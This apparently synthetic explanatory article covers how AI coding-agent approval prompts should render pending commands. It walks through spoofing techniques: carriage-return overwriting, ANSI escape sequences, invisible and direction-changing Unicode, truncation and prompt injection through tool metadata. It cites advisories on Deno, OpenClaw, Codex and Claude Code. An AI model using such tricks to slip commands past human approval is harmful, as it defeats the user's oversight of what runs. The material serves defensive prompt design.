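# How AI coding agents should display commands and file edits awaiting approval

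## What does a person approve when a coding agent asks to run a command?

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read a codebase, edit files and run shell commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI work in a terminal, while Cursor is a code editor that includes an agent. A shell command may only list a folder, but it can also delete a directory or send a password file across the network, so these programs can ask for approval before acting. The approval prompt is a dialog that shows the pending action and waits for a person to allow or deny it.

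Coding agents differ in which actions require approval. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes one company's in-house agent. In approval mode, it asks for confirmation before edits and shell commands but not before file reads, because asking before every read would slow people down too much. Approved actions run on the developer's own machine, in the real project.

When a coding agent asks to run a command, a person's reading of a few lines of text is the last check before the machine acts, apart from any limits set by a sandbox. Wang (2026) calls this checkpoint the entire security boundary in *Approval Laundering*, a working draft on whether agents stay within the approvals they receive. That is a little strong, since Codex CLI also has sandbox settings that limit what a command can touch. The text the person reads can also differ from the string of characters in memory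 that the machine runs.

### One command, two paths

A model only produces text, so to run the tests after changing some code, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request, with named arguments, for the agent program to act. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the Claude Code documentation, lists the arguments for the tool that runs shell commands. `command` holds the command string, such as `npm test`. `description` is an optional note on what the command does, such as "Run test suite". Two more arguments set a time limit and whether the command runs in the background. Only the contents of `command` go to the shell, so the same command runs even if the model's description of it is wrong.

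The agent program then checks the call against its rules. An allow rule can let the command through without a prompt, and a deny rule can block it. Claude Code users can also install hooks, small scripts that run after the model has written the arguments and before the program processes the call. Wang notes that a hook can allow, deny or rewrite the call. So the pending command, the exact string that the program will pass to the shell if the person approves, may differ from the one the model wrote.

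If no rule decides whether the command may run, the agent holds one copy for the shell and shows another on the screen. The display code may colour, wrap, indent, shorten or format the copy on the screen, but this doesn't change the copy held for the shell.

It is normal for a program to display text that differs from the text it holds in memory. Claude Code, for example, has a type of hook called MessageDisplay that replaces the model's messages on the screen while the stored transcript keeps the original. The hook applies only to the model's messages, so a tool call with no message text does not trigger it. A mismatch does little harm in a chat message, but it matters more in a pending command, because the person decides based on the text on the screen and the program runs the text in memory.

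### What a shell, a terminal and an editor do with the same string

A shell splits the string into words at spaces and tabs, treats a newline as the end of a command, and gives special meaning to characters such as quotation marks, `$`, `*` and `;`. It treats nearly everything else as plain data, including some characters that a reader might expect to have an effect. For example, pressing backspace at the keyboard erases a letter because a line editor handles the keystroke before the text reaches the shell. If a program passes a string containing a backspace directly to the shell, the backspace erases nothing and becomes part of a word.

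A terminal does nearly the opposite of the shell. It prints `$` and `*` like any other character. But it receives text and instructions in a single stream, so it prints most characters and treats the rest as instructions. The backspace, which had no special meaning to the shell, moves the terminal's cursor one place to the left.

Many editor panels are in effect small web pages, and HTML normally collapses a run of spaces into one. If the panel also treats its text as Markdown, a light formatting language, text between double underscores becomes bold. The panel would then show `cat __init__.py` as cat **init**.py, which names a different file. `__init__.py` is a standard file name in Python, so this mismatch can happen without an attacker.

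### Code points and what appears on the screen

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, gives every character a number called a code point, written as U+ and a hexadecimal figure, such as U+0041 for `A`. A string stores code points, which fonts and layout software turn into shapes. Different sequences of code points can look the same. The letter é can be one code point (U+00E9) or two (a plain `e` followed by U+0301, a combining accent), so on most Linux systems a folder can hold two files whose names look identical but differ in this way. The Latin `a` and the Cyrillic `а` also look the same in most fonts but have different code points.

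Some code points have no visible shape. Among them are the control characters (U+0000 to U+001F and U+007F to U+009F), which instruct a device instead of displaying a symbol. The carriage return, U+000D, moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the next text overwrites what was there. Progress bars use this to count from 1% to 100% on one line. The terminal receives a hundred numbers, but only the last stays visible.

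The control character ESC (U+001B) usually begins a longer instruction called an escape sequence. To print the word "error" in red, a compiler sends ESC and `[31m`, then the word, then another sequence to restore the normal colour. MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats colour changes as mild compared with sequences that move the cursor anywhere, clear the screen, or draw fake prompts inside an interactive program. The entry traces attacks using escape sequences back to at least 1994, and its April 2026 revision notes renewed interest because the output of language models has become a new source of them.

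Invisible characters display as nothing or as blank space. People often pick up one of them, the no-break space (U+00A0), when they copy text from a web page. If it replaces the ordinary space in `npm test`, the command looks normal, but the shell does not split it there. The shell searches for a single program with that eight-character name and reports that it does not exist. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one family picture, and *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of whether models follow hidden text, warns that deleting every zero-width character would break such emoji and some Indic scripts. The study also covers the tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, most of which are invisible counterparts of ordinary keyboard characters. It found that models with access to tools could decode text in invisible characters, so a file can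 contain a sentence that a model can read but the file's owner cannot see.

The number of invisible characters depends on the program displaying them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept the 130 that showed no symbol and did not disturb the layout. Some browsers and text editors still show some of those 130 as a symbol or a gap. The count also leaves out blank characters from other categories, such as the no-break space. If a tool relies on a fixed list of invisible characters, that list is therefore likely to contain errors or omissions.

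Bidirectional controls are invisible characters that change the order in which nearby text is displayed. They exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and software can't always determine the correct display order when a line mixes them with English or digits. After a right-to-left override (U+202E), software that applies the control displays the stored letters `abc` as `cba`, but a shell still reads them as `abc`.

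### Who can put such characters into a prompt

An intruder who already controls the machine has no use for any of this. The people who matter here can only supply text.

The most obvious way for strangers' text to get into a command is through a repository. An agent reads source files and documentation that strangers wrote, and the model may copy a line from them into a command. File names can also introduce odd characters, because Linux allows any character in a name except the slash and the null character. A model that proposes to format every file in a folder may include those characters in the pending command while doing exactly what the user asked.

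Tool servers are a third source. These separate programs, often from outside suppliers, give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. Each server sends a name and a description for every tool it offers. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that this metadata reaches the approval view and the model by two independent code paths, and that nothing in the protocol ensures that the two versions match.

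An attacker can act through the model itself by prompt injection, in which the model takes text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the first formal account of the indirect form, in which the instruction arrives with outside material. Prompt injection can lead a model to propose a harmful command, and the approval prompt exists partly to let a person catch that command. If the injected text can also determine the command's characters, it has some influence over how the command looks to that person.

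### The display requirement

The prompt must therefore show the exact command that will run, and two different commands must never look the same in it. This idea comes from digital signing. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, with coining the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, observes that a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits. Its first requirement is that the display and the signing device receive exactly the same bits.

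Weng applies the idea to coding agents and calls it Consent Integrity. The test has to be stricter for a command than for a contract. Lioy and colleagues accept two presentations of a document if they are equivalent in meaning, so a blurry fax of an order is still valid. But changing one character of `npm test` can make it fail instead of running the tests. If D(c) is what the prompt displays when command c is pending, then D(c₁) and D(c₂) must differ whenever c₁ and c₂ differ, and approving D(c) must run c and nothing else.

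*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the complete call, including its parameters, when it asks for approval, then resumes from that saved copy so that the parameters cannot change while the person decides. This ensures that the tool runs the call the person approved, but the screen may still display that call badly. Wang notes more generally that however tightly a program ties an approval to an action, a display that loses information can still lead someone to approve what they did not understand.

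The requirement also covers only the text of the command, not everything that happens when it runs. In one of Wang's experiments, the user's settings allowed exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, and the repository contained a script that added every changed file before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the permission was not meant to cover. Wang planted the script, so the 45% rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects. But even a prompt that displayed the command perfectly would not have revealed that the script would add those files.

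Within the boundary, a prompt can fail in three ways. One is altered text, where the screen shows different characters from those in the command or shows them in a different order. Markdown formatting can remove the underscores from `__init__.py`, and bidirectional control characters can reorder letters on the screen. Sanitizing text for display can also alter it. MITRE records a case in which a permission dialog removed escape sequences from the file name it displayed, but the real name still contained them, so a user could grant access to the wrong file.

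Unseen characters are a different failure. Every letter on the screen is correct and in its place, but the command contains a character the reader doesn't notice. It may be a zero-width space, which is invisible, or a no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space. Look-alike letters loosely fit here too, because the screen draws the Cyrillic `а` but the reader doesn't see that it differs from the Latin one.

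An approval dialog can leave part of a command out of view even when the command contains no unusual characters. The program truncates the command when it cuts it after a few lines, folds it behind a button, or lets it scroll out of view. Weng describes an attack on approval dialogs, published in 2025 by researchers at the security company Checkmarx, that can use harmless filler to push the dangerous part of a command off the visible area. A filter that caught every control character and invisible character would still miss that command, because any keyboard can type all the characters in it.

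## What should the prompt do with control characters and escape sequences?

Suppose an agent proposes a shell command made up of `rm a`, a carriage return and `ls b`, and the approval prompt sends it to the terminal unchanged. The terminal draws `rm a`, moves the cursor back to the start of the line and draws `ls b` over it. The person reads `ls b`, a harmless request to list a file, and approves the command.

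Bash reads the same nine characters differently. A carriage return doesn't separate words in Bash, so the shell runs `rm` on two file names. The first is `a`, the carriage return and `ls` joined together. That file probably doesn't exist, so `rm` reports an error for it. The second is `b`, which `rm` deletes. It doesn't delete the file `a`, although the hidden half of the line appeared to say it would.

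The second half completely covers the first only because both are four characters long. A carriage return moves the cursor without erasing anything, so `rm abc` with the same ending would leave `ls bbc` on the screen. The leftover characters aren't much of a safeguard, since a few trailing spaces would cover them.

Other programs interpret the string in still other ways. If an agent types its commands into a live terminal session instead of passing them to Bash in one piece, the carriage return acts as the Enter key, and the shell runs `rm a` and then `ls b`. PowerShell also ends a line at a carriage return. An editor panel built as a web page should show `rm a ls b`, which looks like `rm` with three file names, because the CSS standard has browsers treat a raw carriage return as a space. A prompt that tried to show what the command means would have to handle all of these cases correctly.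 Showing which characters the command contains is simpler and is enough to meet the display requirement.

Such a string can appear without an attacker. Many models write their tool calls in JSON, where `\r` stands for a carriage return and a literal backslash must be written as `\\`. If a model writes `cd C:\reports` with only one backslash, the command becomes `cd C:`, a carriage return and `eports`. A prompt that prints this raw in a terminal shows only `eports`.

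### Deleting the character

Stripping the carriage return only from the copy on the screen fails the test, because two different commands then share one display. The prompt would show `rm als b`, which is better than `ls b` because the person sees `rm` and sees that `b` will be deleted. But the prompt would look exactly the same for a command that deletes a file named `als`.

The error looks small in this example, but it was larger in Deno, whose permission prompt failed twice. Deno runs JavaScript and TypeScript and asks the user before letting a script read a file or start another program. It isn't an AI tool, but its prompt does the same job as a coding agent's.

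Deno's permission prompt at first printed raw text. JuliaLang's *Interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI neutralization*, a republished Deno advisory, explains that a script could insert escape sequences into the line showing where the request came from. These made the terminal erase the real lines, and the script could then print its own, so that the user saw a request to run `echo` when the script was requesting to run `cat`. The demonstration worked on version 1.31.1, and Deno released the fix in 1.31.2.

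That fix led to the second flaw, which is of the kind that MITRE records. Deno stripped escape sequences from the prompt but not from the request itself. JuliaLang's *Deno's `deno_runtime` vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping* records a case in which the prompt asked about `/tmp/hellotc/hosts` but the permission covered `/etc/hosts`, a system file. The odd name in the prompt came from the way the filter removed escape sequences. These have no fixed length. After ESC and `[`, a sequence can contain any number of digits and punctuation marks, and it usually ends with a letter. The requested path contained the beginning of a sequence but no proper end, so the filter treated the next part of the path as the rest of the sequence and deleted it. The deleted part contained the steps that led out of `/tmp`. OSV's *CVE-2024-27936* (2024), an entry in an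 open vulnerability database, gives the affected range as 1.32.1 up to, but not including, 1.41.0.

The correct prompt in the Deno advisory shows the resolved path, `/etc/hosts`, which contains no escape sequences. This is probably the best display for a file permission because it names what the permission covers. A shell command has no equivalent, since nobody can fully resolve it without running it.

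A tool can also strip the character before doing anything else, so that it both shows and runs `rm als b`. The person then approves exactly what Bash receives, and no two commands that can run look alike. Stripping can even repair a command. If a model copies a file name from coloured terminal output along with its colour codes, stripping them restores the real name. In the worked example, though, stripping creates a new command that deletes `als`, which the model never proposed. If a file with that name exists, the person will approve its deletion without seeing that the tool changed the command, even though the prompt accurately shows what will run.

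### Showing the character, or refusing the command

A visible escape leaves the pending command unchanged and displays a stand-in for the character, as in `rm a[CR]ls b`. Many developers won't know offhand what a carriage return does in the middle of a command, but the line looks wrong, as it should. The method works with any shell because the tool doesn't have to interpret anything.

The stand-in `[CR]` for a carriage return is also text that anyone can type. In Bash, for example, `a[CR]ls` is a pattern that matches the file names `aCls` and `aRls`. If the prompt prints its stand-in as plain text, a command with a carriage return looks the same as a command with that pattern. The tool must either draw its stand-ins in a style that the command's own text cannot produce, or use a notation that also escapes its own marker.

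The prompt can also handle the command without misleading the user by refusing it, which means offering no way to approve it. This is a minor restriction for shell commands, because shells already have printable spellings for control characters. In Bash, `$'a\rls'` means the same file name, including the carriage return. The model can therefore rewrite the command as `rm $'a\rls' b`, and the prompt can show every character.

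In skills and custom commands, Claude Code now refuses to run a `!` shell command that contains raw control characters other than tab and newline, according to Anthropic's changelog entry for 5 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Skills and custom commands are instructions, stored in files, that a user can call by name. A `!` in front of a command in such a file tells Claude Code to run the command and put its output into the instructions. The files can come with a repository, so a stranger may have written the command. The worked example would no longer run if it were in one of these files.

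The refusal comes with a message that shows where the characters are. With only an "invalid command" error, the person would see nothing wrong with the line. The changelog entry covers only these embedded commands and does not mention the ordinary case, in which the model proposes a command and the person gets an approval prompt.

| Treatment | The person reads | Bash receives | Can a different command look the same? |
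|---|---|---|---|
| Print raw | `ls b` | `rm a`, carriage return, `ls b` | Yes: `ls b` |
| Strip for display only | `rm als b` | `rm a`, carriage return, `ls b` | Yes: `rm als b` |
| Strip before display and execution | `rm als b` | `rm als b` | No, but the tool has changed the command |
| Visible escape | `rm a[CR]ls b` | `rm a`, carriage return, `ls b` | No, if the command cannot imitate the escape |
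| Refuse | A message that points to the carriage return | Nothing | No |

Refusing commands that contain control characters can cause problems when the character is a carriage return. Text files from Windows end each line with a carriage return and a newline, so a multi-line command from such a file contains a carriage return on every line. Bash usually fails on these commands anyway because it treats the carriage return as part of the last word, so `npm test` looks for a script whose name ends in a carriage return. A clear refusal is better than that failure. But a command that writes a Windows batch file may need the carriage returns, and the model would have to produce them with `printf` or use its file-editing tool.

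Refusing also makes no sense when an existing file has a control character in its name. A user may well ask an agent to delete a file whose name contains a carriage return. If the agent's delete tool takes a path directly, without a shell, there is no other way to write that path. The prompt has to show the carriage return as a visible escape and let the user decide.

A tool should refuse shell commands that contain raw control characters other than tab and newline, and it should escape control characters in everything else it shows for approval. Stripping them is tolerable for decoration that nobody relies on, but it is a poor choice for anything that identifies what the person is about to allow.

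### The record of Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex

In the best-known early test, from April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter escape sequences in the descriptions and outputs of tools from outside servers (*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*). The testers built a tool whose output contained a sentence in white text, which the user couldn't see on a white background. The model read the sentence and then recommended downloads from the server named in it. The company also lists sequences that move the cursor to overwrite earlier text, clear the screen, or show one web address while the link leads to another.

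This test is limited evidence about approval prompts, because it concerned text from tools and the testers did not examine how Claude Code displayed a pending command. The white letters would also stand out in a terminal with a dark background, though the cursor movements don't depend on the user's colours.

The version is old, and Anthropic has changed a good deal since. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates*, lists a fix from 6 August 2026 for commands that used padding with tabs or invisible characters to hide parts of themselves from the approval dialog. The same release fixed a flaw that let commands hide parts of themselves from the automatic permission checks, so for a while neither the dialog nor the checks reliably covered the whole command. On 2 October, Anthropic fixed a built-in GitHub tool that had sent control characters from file names and error messages to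 the terminal. Trail of Bits had reported the same class of mistake in a different component a year and a half earlier. The mistake seems easy to fix but also easy to reintroduce in new components.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, had a flaw in its approval prompt that affected people using it through ACP, the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents with editors and other programs. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) reports that in versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24, a tool's title could carry escape sequences into the prompt and the permission logs. Whoever supplied the title could make the terminal display something other than the real request. OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), the catalogue record for the same flaw, also identifies malicious tool titles as the means of attack.

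OpenClaw's developers fixed this by cleaning the titles at their source and widening the filter to all CSI sequences, which begin with ESC and `[` and include cursor movement and erasing as well as colour. The advisory's text gives 2026.3.25 as the first patched version, but its machine-readable range ends at 2026.3.28, so the later version is safer to install. The fix still strips sequences, so two different titles can end up looking the same. That does less harm than it would in a command, because the title isn't what runs, but a person in a hurry may read only the title.

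For shell commands, OpenClaw took a better approach but applied it to too few characters. A code change, OpenClaw's *Security*, makes the prompt print a zero-width space as `\u{200B}`, while the string that runs keeps the real character. The developers added a test for both behaviors. But the function replaces only characters in Unicode's "Format" category. The carriage return, backspace and ESC belong to the "Control" category, so the worked example would pass through unchanged.

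Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) covers CVE-2026-19591, which let an attacker run code once the user had opened a malicious folder. The advisory places the flaw in how Codex parsed arguments to git commands and mentions no fault in what Codex displayed. It is therefore an execution flaw, though the title could suggest a problem with terminal escape sequences. OpenAI has released an update for it.

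### Why filters let characters through

Most filters for terminal text remove whatever is on a list of dangerous things. The list usually begins with ESC, and sometimes ESC is the only entry. Trail of Bits says the simplest approach is to replace every ESC byte (hexadecimal 1b) with a placeholder, since every escape sequence in modern terminals starts with that byte. This would have stopped everything in the company's demonstrations, but it would not stop the worked example, because a carriage return doesn't need ESC. It would also miss backspaces, which don't need ESC either.

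Some terminals also accept the single character U+009B in place of ESC and `[`, so a filter that looks only for ESC can miss escape sequences. The filter has to work on whole characters instead of bytes, because removing every 9b byte would also corrupt the Czech letter ě, which contains that byte in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text.

Allowlists have a similar weakness. MITRE recommends that programs that send a model's output to a terminal allow only printable characters and chosen whitespace. This is sound advice, and much safer than blocking a list of known dangers, but the examples of acceptable whitespace are "a carriage return or newline". Allowing these may be fine in a chat message, but in a pending command it lets the worked example through.

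The same choice appears in real code. Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1* contains the sanitizer of an open-source coding agent for the terminal. The sanitizer is more careful than most, removing backspaces and handling U+009B together with whatever follows it. But it keeps carriage returns, presumably because of Windows line endings, and one of its tests checks that it does. A carriage return can still do harm, depending on how the rest of the program draws the line.

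An OSC sequence, which begins with ESC and `]`, can set the window title, make a link or access the clipboard. It ends with either the bell character, U+0007, or ESC and a backslash. When a sequence ends the second way, a filter that looks only for the bell either leaves it in place or deletes everything up to the next bell, including ordinary text. The atomcode sanitizer handles both endings, but if a sequence has neither, it deletes the rest of the text. If an approval prompt stripped sequences only for display, the user wouldn't see anything after that point, but it would still run.

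Deleting escape sequences can also create new ones. If the input contains a stray ESC, then a complete colour code, then the tail of a sequence that clears the screen, a filter that removes complete sequences in one pass will delete the colour code and leave the ESC directly before the tail. Together they form a working sequence that clears the screen. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would prevent this, and so would deleting every ESC. Replacing each sequence with a placeholder also works, because the placeholder separates the text on either side.

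Another mistake is to check the text too early. MITRE mentions removing escape codes from a model's vocabulary during training, but rates the effectiveness as limited because an attacker might get the model to assemble a code from several pieces. JSON tool calls make this even easier, because the model writes the six printable characters `\u001b`, which become ESC only when the agent program decodes the call.

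A prompt can also escape control characters correctly and then undo the escaping when it prints the text. If it turns a carriage return into the two characters `\r` and passes the result to a printing function that interprets backslashes, such as `echo -e` in Bash, the function turns them back into a carriage return. This is a case of decoding the same input twice, which MITRE warns against in general terms.

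Most of these errors occur because a stripping filter has to find where a sequence ends, and its result has to match that of every terminal its users might have. The Deno filter got this wrong with one malformed sequence. Visible escaping avoids this problem by replacing ESC with a printable stand-in, so the terminal treats the characters after it as ordinary text. The prompt can print those characters unchanged, though they will look like clutter.

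### A rule for each character

The following procedure turns a pending command into text that is safe to print. It uses a backslash as its marker.

```
to display a command:
    if it contains U+0000 or is not valid Unicode, refuse it
    otherwise, for each character in turn:
        backslash                   ->  print \\
        tab                         ->  print \t
        newline                     ->  start a new numbered line
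        any other character from
        U+0000 to U+001F or from
        U+007F to U+009F            ->  print \x and two hex digits
        anything else               ->  print it unchanged
```

In the worked example, the procedure copies `rm a`, prints the carriage return as `\x0D`, and copies the rest, so the prompt shows `rm a\x0Dls b`. A tool that refuses raw control characters can use the same procedure for its error message, which must also show the command safely. Invisible characters outside these ranges need their own rules, which would go in the last line of the procedure.

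The null character, U+0000, gets special treatment because the operating system ends a program's argument at the first null. A command that contains one cannot reach the shell as written, so even an accurate display would show something that cannot run. Invalid Unicode causes a similar problem because JSON can contain half of a two-part character, which many programs silently replace with a different character when they pass the text on.

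Doubling backslashes is the rule that people are most tempted to leave out. Without it, a carriage return and the typed characters `\x0D` would look the same. In the earlier Windows path example, if a tool prints a carriage return as `\r` and leaves real backslashes alone, the broken command containing the carriage return displays as `cd C:\reports`, exactly like the correct command. OpenClaw's function has this gap, so it displays a typed `\u{200B}` the same way as a real zero-width space.

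Once backslashes are doubled, no two commands can share a display, because the displayed text can be read from left to right in only one way. Any character other than a backslash stands for itself. After a backslash, a second backslash means a real backslash, `t` means a tab, and `x` means that exactly two more digits belong to the escape. The line numbers mark the newlines. The number of digits has to be fixed so that only one reading is possible. If the procedure printed U+0001 as `\x1`, then that character followed by a typed `2` would look like U+0012.

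Doubling backslashes makes Windows paths, regular expressions and the `\;` that ends many `find` commands harder to read. A tool can avoid most of this by using the notation only when the command contains a tab or another character that needs an escape. Other commands then appear exactly as written. Whenever the tool uses the notation, it must print a notice above the command so that readers can tell an escaped `\x0D` from a typed one.

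Tabs need a rule because their width varies. A terminal moves to the next tab stop, so a single tab can take up one to eight columns, and a run of them can push the rest of a command out of view. Claude Code's August fix dealt with this kind of padding. The point from which tab stops are counted can also vary. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to count them from the start of the text instead of the edge of the screen. If the prompt prints each tab as `\t`, it always takes two columns and a run of forty is easy to notice, but a command that writes indented source code to a file will be full of `\t`.

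The prompt must distinguish newlines from ordinary wrapping. Without line numbers, a long command that wraps at the edge of the window looks just like two separate commands. The numbers should be in a margin where the command's text never appears. The command cannot write there once the procedure has removed every means of moving the cursor.

A program could show the command as a JSON string, since JSON already escapes control characters below U+0020 and doubles backslashes. JavaScript's built-in function for this would print the worked example as `"rm a\rls b"`. However, it does not escape U+007F or the range from U+0080 to U+009F, so U+009B would still reach the terminal. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code's own JSON output on 26 October 2026, and the changelog notes that "parsed values are unchanged". A program that reads the output therefore gets back exactly the original text, and an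 approval prompt needs escapes that are reversible in the same way.

### Keeping the tool's own colours

A tool can still colour the word `rm` red or print its own headings in bold, as long as it filters the command into safe text before adding its own formatting codes. The codes then never pass through the filter, so the filter doesn't need an exception for them.

If a tool assembles the whole prompt and then filters out everything except colour codes, the filter can't distinguish the tool's own codes from those that came with the command. The atomcode sanitizer has a function that filters text this way. According to a comment in its code, colour codes are purely cosmetic, but developers should use the function only on text that the program has written itself, because colour can hide words (black letters on black) or imitate part of the interface, such as a green tick next to a false statement.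 The white letters in the Trail of Bits test show why this warning is right.

A syntax highlighter has to recognise the parts of a command before it can colour them. The tool can let the highlighter divide the original command into pieces, then escape each piece before adding colour. Escaping the whole command before highlighting it is also safe, but the highlighter may colour it oddly because `\x0D` means nothing in Bash.

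Some libraries for drawing terminal interfaces drop control characters automatically. A tool built on one of them removes these characters from the display but not from the command, even if nobody chose that behavior. The worked example makes a good automated test for this in any agent, including Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The test passes the nine characters to the approval dialog and checks what the dialog displays, without running anything. If it shows `ls b`, the dialog is printing raw text. If it shows `rm als b`, something has stripped the carriage return, and the test should also check the string that the tool has kept for the shell, because only that string shows whether the person would be approving the command that runs.

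## How should the prompt show invisible and direction-changing characters?

The procedure for control characters prints all other characters unchanged, including invisible ones. One of OpenClaw's tests for its approval prompt uses the command `bash safe.sh` with a zero-width space (U+200B) before the dot. Bash treats that name as a different file from the ordinary `safe.sh`, and a project can contain both. Someone who has read the ordinary script and found it harmless may approve the command, which then runs the other script.

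If only the ordinary file exists, the command normally fails, with an error message that seems to name a file that exists. But the older Mac file system, HFS+, ignores some invisible characters when it compares names, such as the zero-width joiner and the right-to-left override, so a name that contains one can still refer to the file without it. In 2014 Git's developers had to block folder names that differed from `.git` only by such a character, because a repository could use one to overwrite Git's own settings. A deny rule that compares text exactly would also miss such a name.

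Bash and PowerShell both treat zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and tag characters as ordinary parts of a word. But PowerShell separates words at every character in Unicode's "Space Separator" category, so `npm test` with a no-break space runs normally in PowerShell and fails in Bash. PowerShell also accepts curly quotation marks as quotation marks and an en dash as a hyphen, while Bash treats both as plain text. Those characters are visible, but few people would notice them in a small monospaced font.

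### Text that runs the other way

Suppose a folder contains a file named `report[U+202E]txt.sh`, where the bracketed part is a single right-to-left override character. Software that applies the override shows the name as `reporths.txt`, so a shell script looks like a text file. Senders of malicious email attachments have long used this trick on Windows, where the actual extension decides which program opens the file.

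The override stays in force until the end of the line unless another character stops it. If the command is `rm report[U+202E]txt.sh notes`, the screen shows `rm reportseton hs.txt`, which seems to delete two files that don't exist. If the prompt prints its own `(y/n)` on the same line, the override can move and reverse that too. In an editor panel built as a web page, the HTML element `bdi` isolates the command so that the override can't affect the rest of the prompt, but it still reorders the characters inside the element.

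GNOME Terminal, Konsole and Apple's Terminal can reorder Hebrew and Arabic text, while xterm and Alacritty draw characters in the order they are stored. A terminal that reorders Hebrew may still discard invisible characters before it arranges the line, in which case a direction override has no effect. A developer who sees nothing odd when testing a prompt in one terminal therefore still knows little about how it will look in others.

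The agent program may also reorder text itself. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic added a right-to-left text setting for Claude Code's mods, extensions that can draw their own text. The setting makes rows read from right to left "on Windows and in VS Code's terminal", which suggests that Claude Code reorders the letters there because the terminal doesn't. OpenClaw can also forward an approval prompt to a chat channel outside the terminal, where the person types a reply to approve the command. Chat programs generally reorder text. OpenClaw's developers test that the forwarded message also shows the zero-width space as `\u{200B}`.

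Text can change order on screen even when it contains no invisible characters. For example, the command `mv ABC XYZ`, where the capital letters stand for Hebrew ones, renames the folder `ABC` to `XYZ`. Software that follows Unicode's ordering rules treats the two names and the space between them as one stretch of Hebrew, and displays the command as `mv ZYX CBA`. Someone who reads Hebrew can get the correct order by reading that stretch from the right, but someone who takes the left-hand name as the source, as in other `mv` commands, will think `XYZ` is being renamed to `ABC`.

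A filter for suspicious characters won't flag that command, because the command contains only letters and spaces. The prompt can keep the words in order by laying out each one separately. In a web panel, the tool can put each word in its own `bdi` element and set the line's direction to left-to-right. Each Hebrew name then reads correctly and the source stays on the left. In a terminal that reorders text, the tool can get the same effect by printing each argument on its own numbered line, but it has to split the command as the shell would.

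### The detection set

OpenClaw escapes only the characters in Unicode's "Format" category. This is a reasonable first attempt, because the category includes all twelve bidirectional controls, the zero-width space, the joiners and the assigned tag characters. But it misses several other invisible characters, because Unicode categorizes characters by purpose rather than by whether they are visible.

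Replacing the blocklist with an allowlist of Unicode categories doesn't solve the problem, because a filter that allows all letters, marks and symbols would still let some invisible characters through. Unicode classes a variation selector, which selects a particular form of the character before it, such as the coloured version of a heart, as a combining mark, like an accent. The Hangul filler counts as a letter because it holds the place of a missing part in a Korean syllable. The blank Braille pattern, a Braille cell with no raised dots, counts as a symbol.

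Unicode also has a property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, for characters that software should not draw unless it specifically supports them. The property covers 4,174 code points, most of them reserved for characters that don't exist yet, so a filter built on it will also catch some future additions. It includes the variation selectors and the Hangul filler. It leaves out ordinary blanks such as the no-break space, because those are supposed to take up room, and it also leaves out the Braille blank.

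| Character | What the screen usually shows | In "Format"? | In Default_Ignorable_Code_Point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Right-to-left override, U+202E | Nothing, but later letters may change order | Yes | Yes |
| Tag letter e, U+E0065 | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Unassigned tag position, U+E0002 | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Variation selector 16, U+FE0F | Nothing, or a change in the emoji before it | No | Yes |
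| Hangul filler, U+3164 | A blank, often two columns wide | No | Yes |
| Interlinear annotation anchor, U+FFF9 | Often nothing | Yes | No |
| No-break space, U+00A0 | A blank | No | No |
| Blank Braille pattern, U+2800 | A blank | No | No |

The two tests miss different characters, so a prompt should use both and add the blanks:

```
a character belongs to the detection set if it is
    in the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, or
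    in the category Format, Line Separator, Paragraph Separator,
        Private Use or Unassigned, or
    in the category Space Separator, except the ordinary space, or
    U+2800 (blank Braille pattern) or U+1D159 (blank musical note)
```

Private-use characters are on the list because their appearance depends on the font. One developer's font may draw a character as a small folder icon, while a colleague's font draws nothing. The last line of the list is probably incomplete, because nothing in Unicode's data marks a symbol as blank.

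The set also includes a few visible characters, such as the Arabic number sign (U+0600), because they are in the "Format" category. These don't need a label, but they are rare, so labeling them does little harm.

JavaScript can test for the ignorable property directly in a regular expression. Python's built-in `re` module can't, so Python developers tend to copy a list of code points, which goes out of date. The check must also look at the original command. Many filters first apply NFKC, a Unicode normalization that merges variants of the same character. NFKC turns a no-break space into an ordinary space, so the filter then misses the no-break space, although it is still in the command that Bash will run.

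### Why the prompt's lines go wrong

A terminal places text on a grid. Most Latin letters take one column, most Chinese characters and emoji take two, and a zero-width space takes none. A program that draws a dialog has to calculate these widths itself to know where each line ends. If its widths differ from the terminal's, text appears in the wrong place.

Suppose a window is 80 columns wide and a command has 70 ordinary letters and 8 Hangul fillers. Some width calculations count every default-ignorable character as zero columns, which gives a total of 70, so the program reserves one row. A terminal that draws each filler two columns wide needs 86 columns. The last six wrap onto the next row, where the program is about to print the answer choices. If the program moves the cursor to that row and prints the choices, they cover the end of the command.

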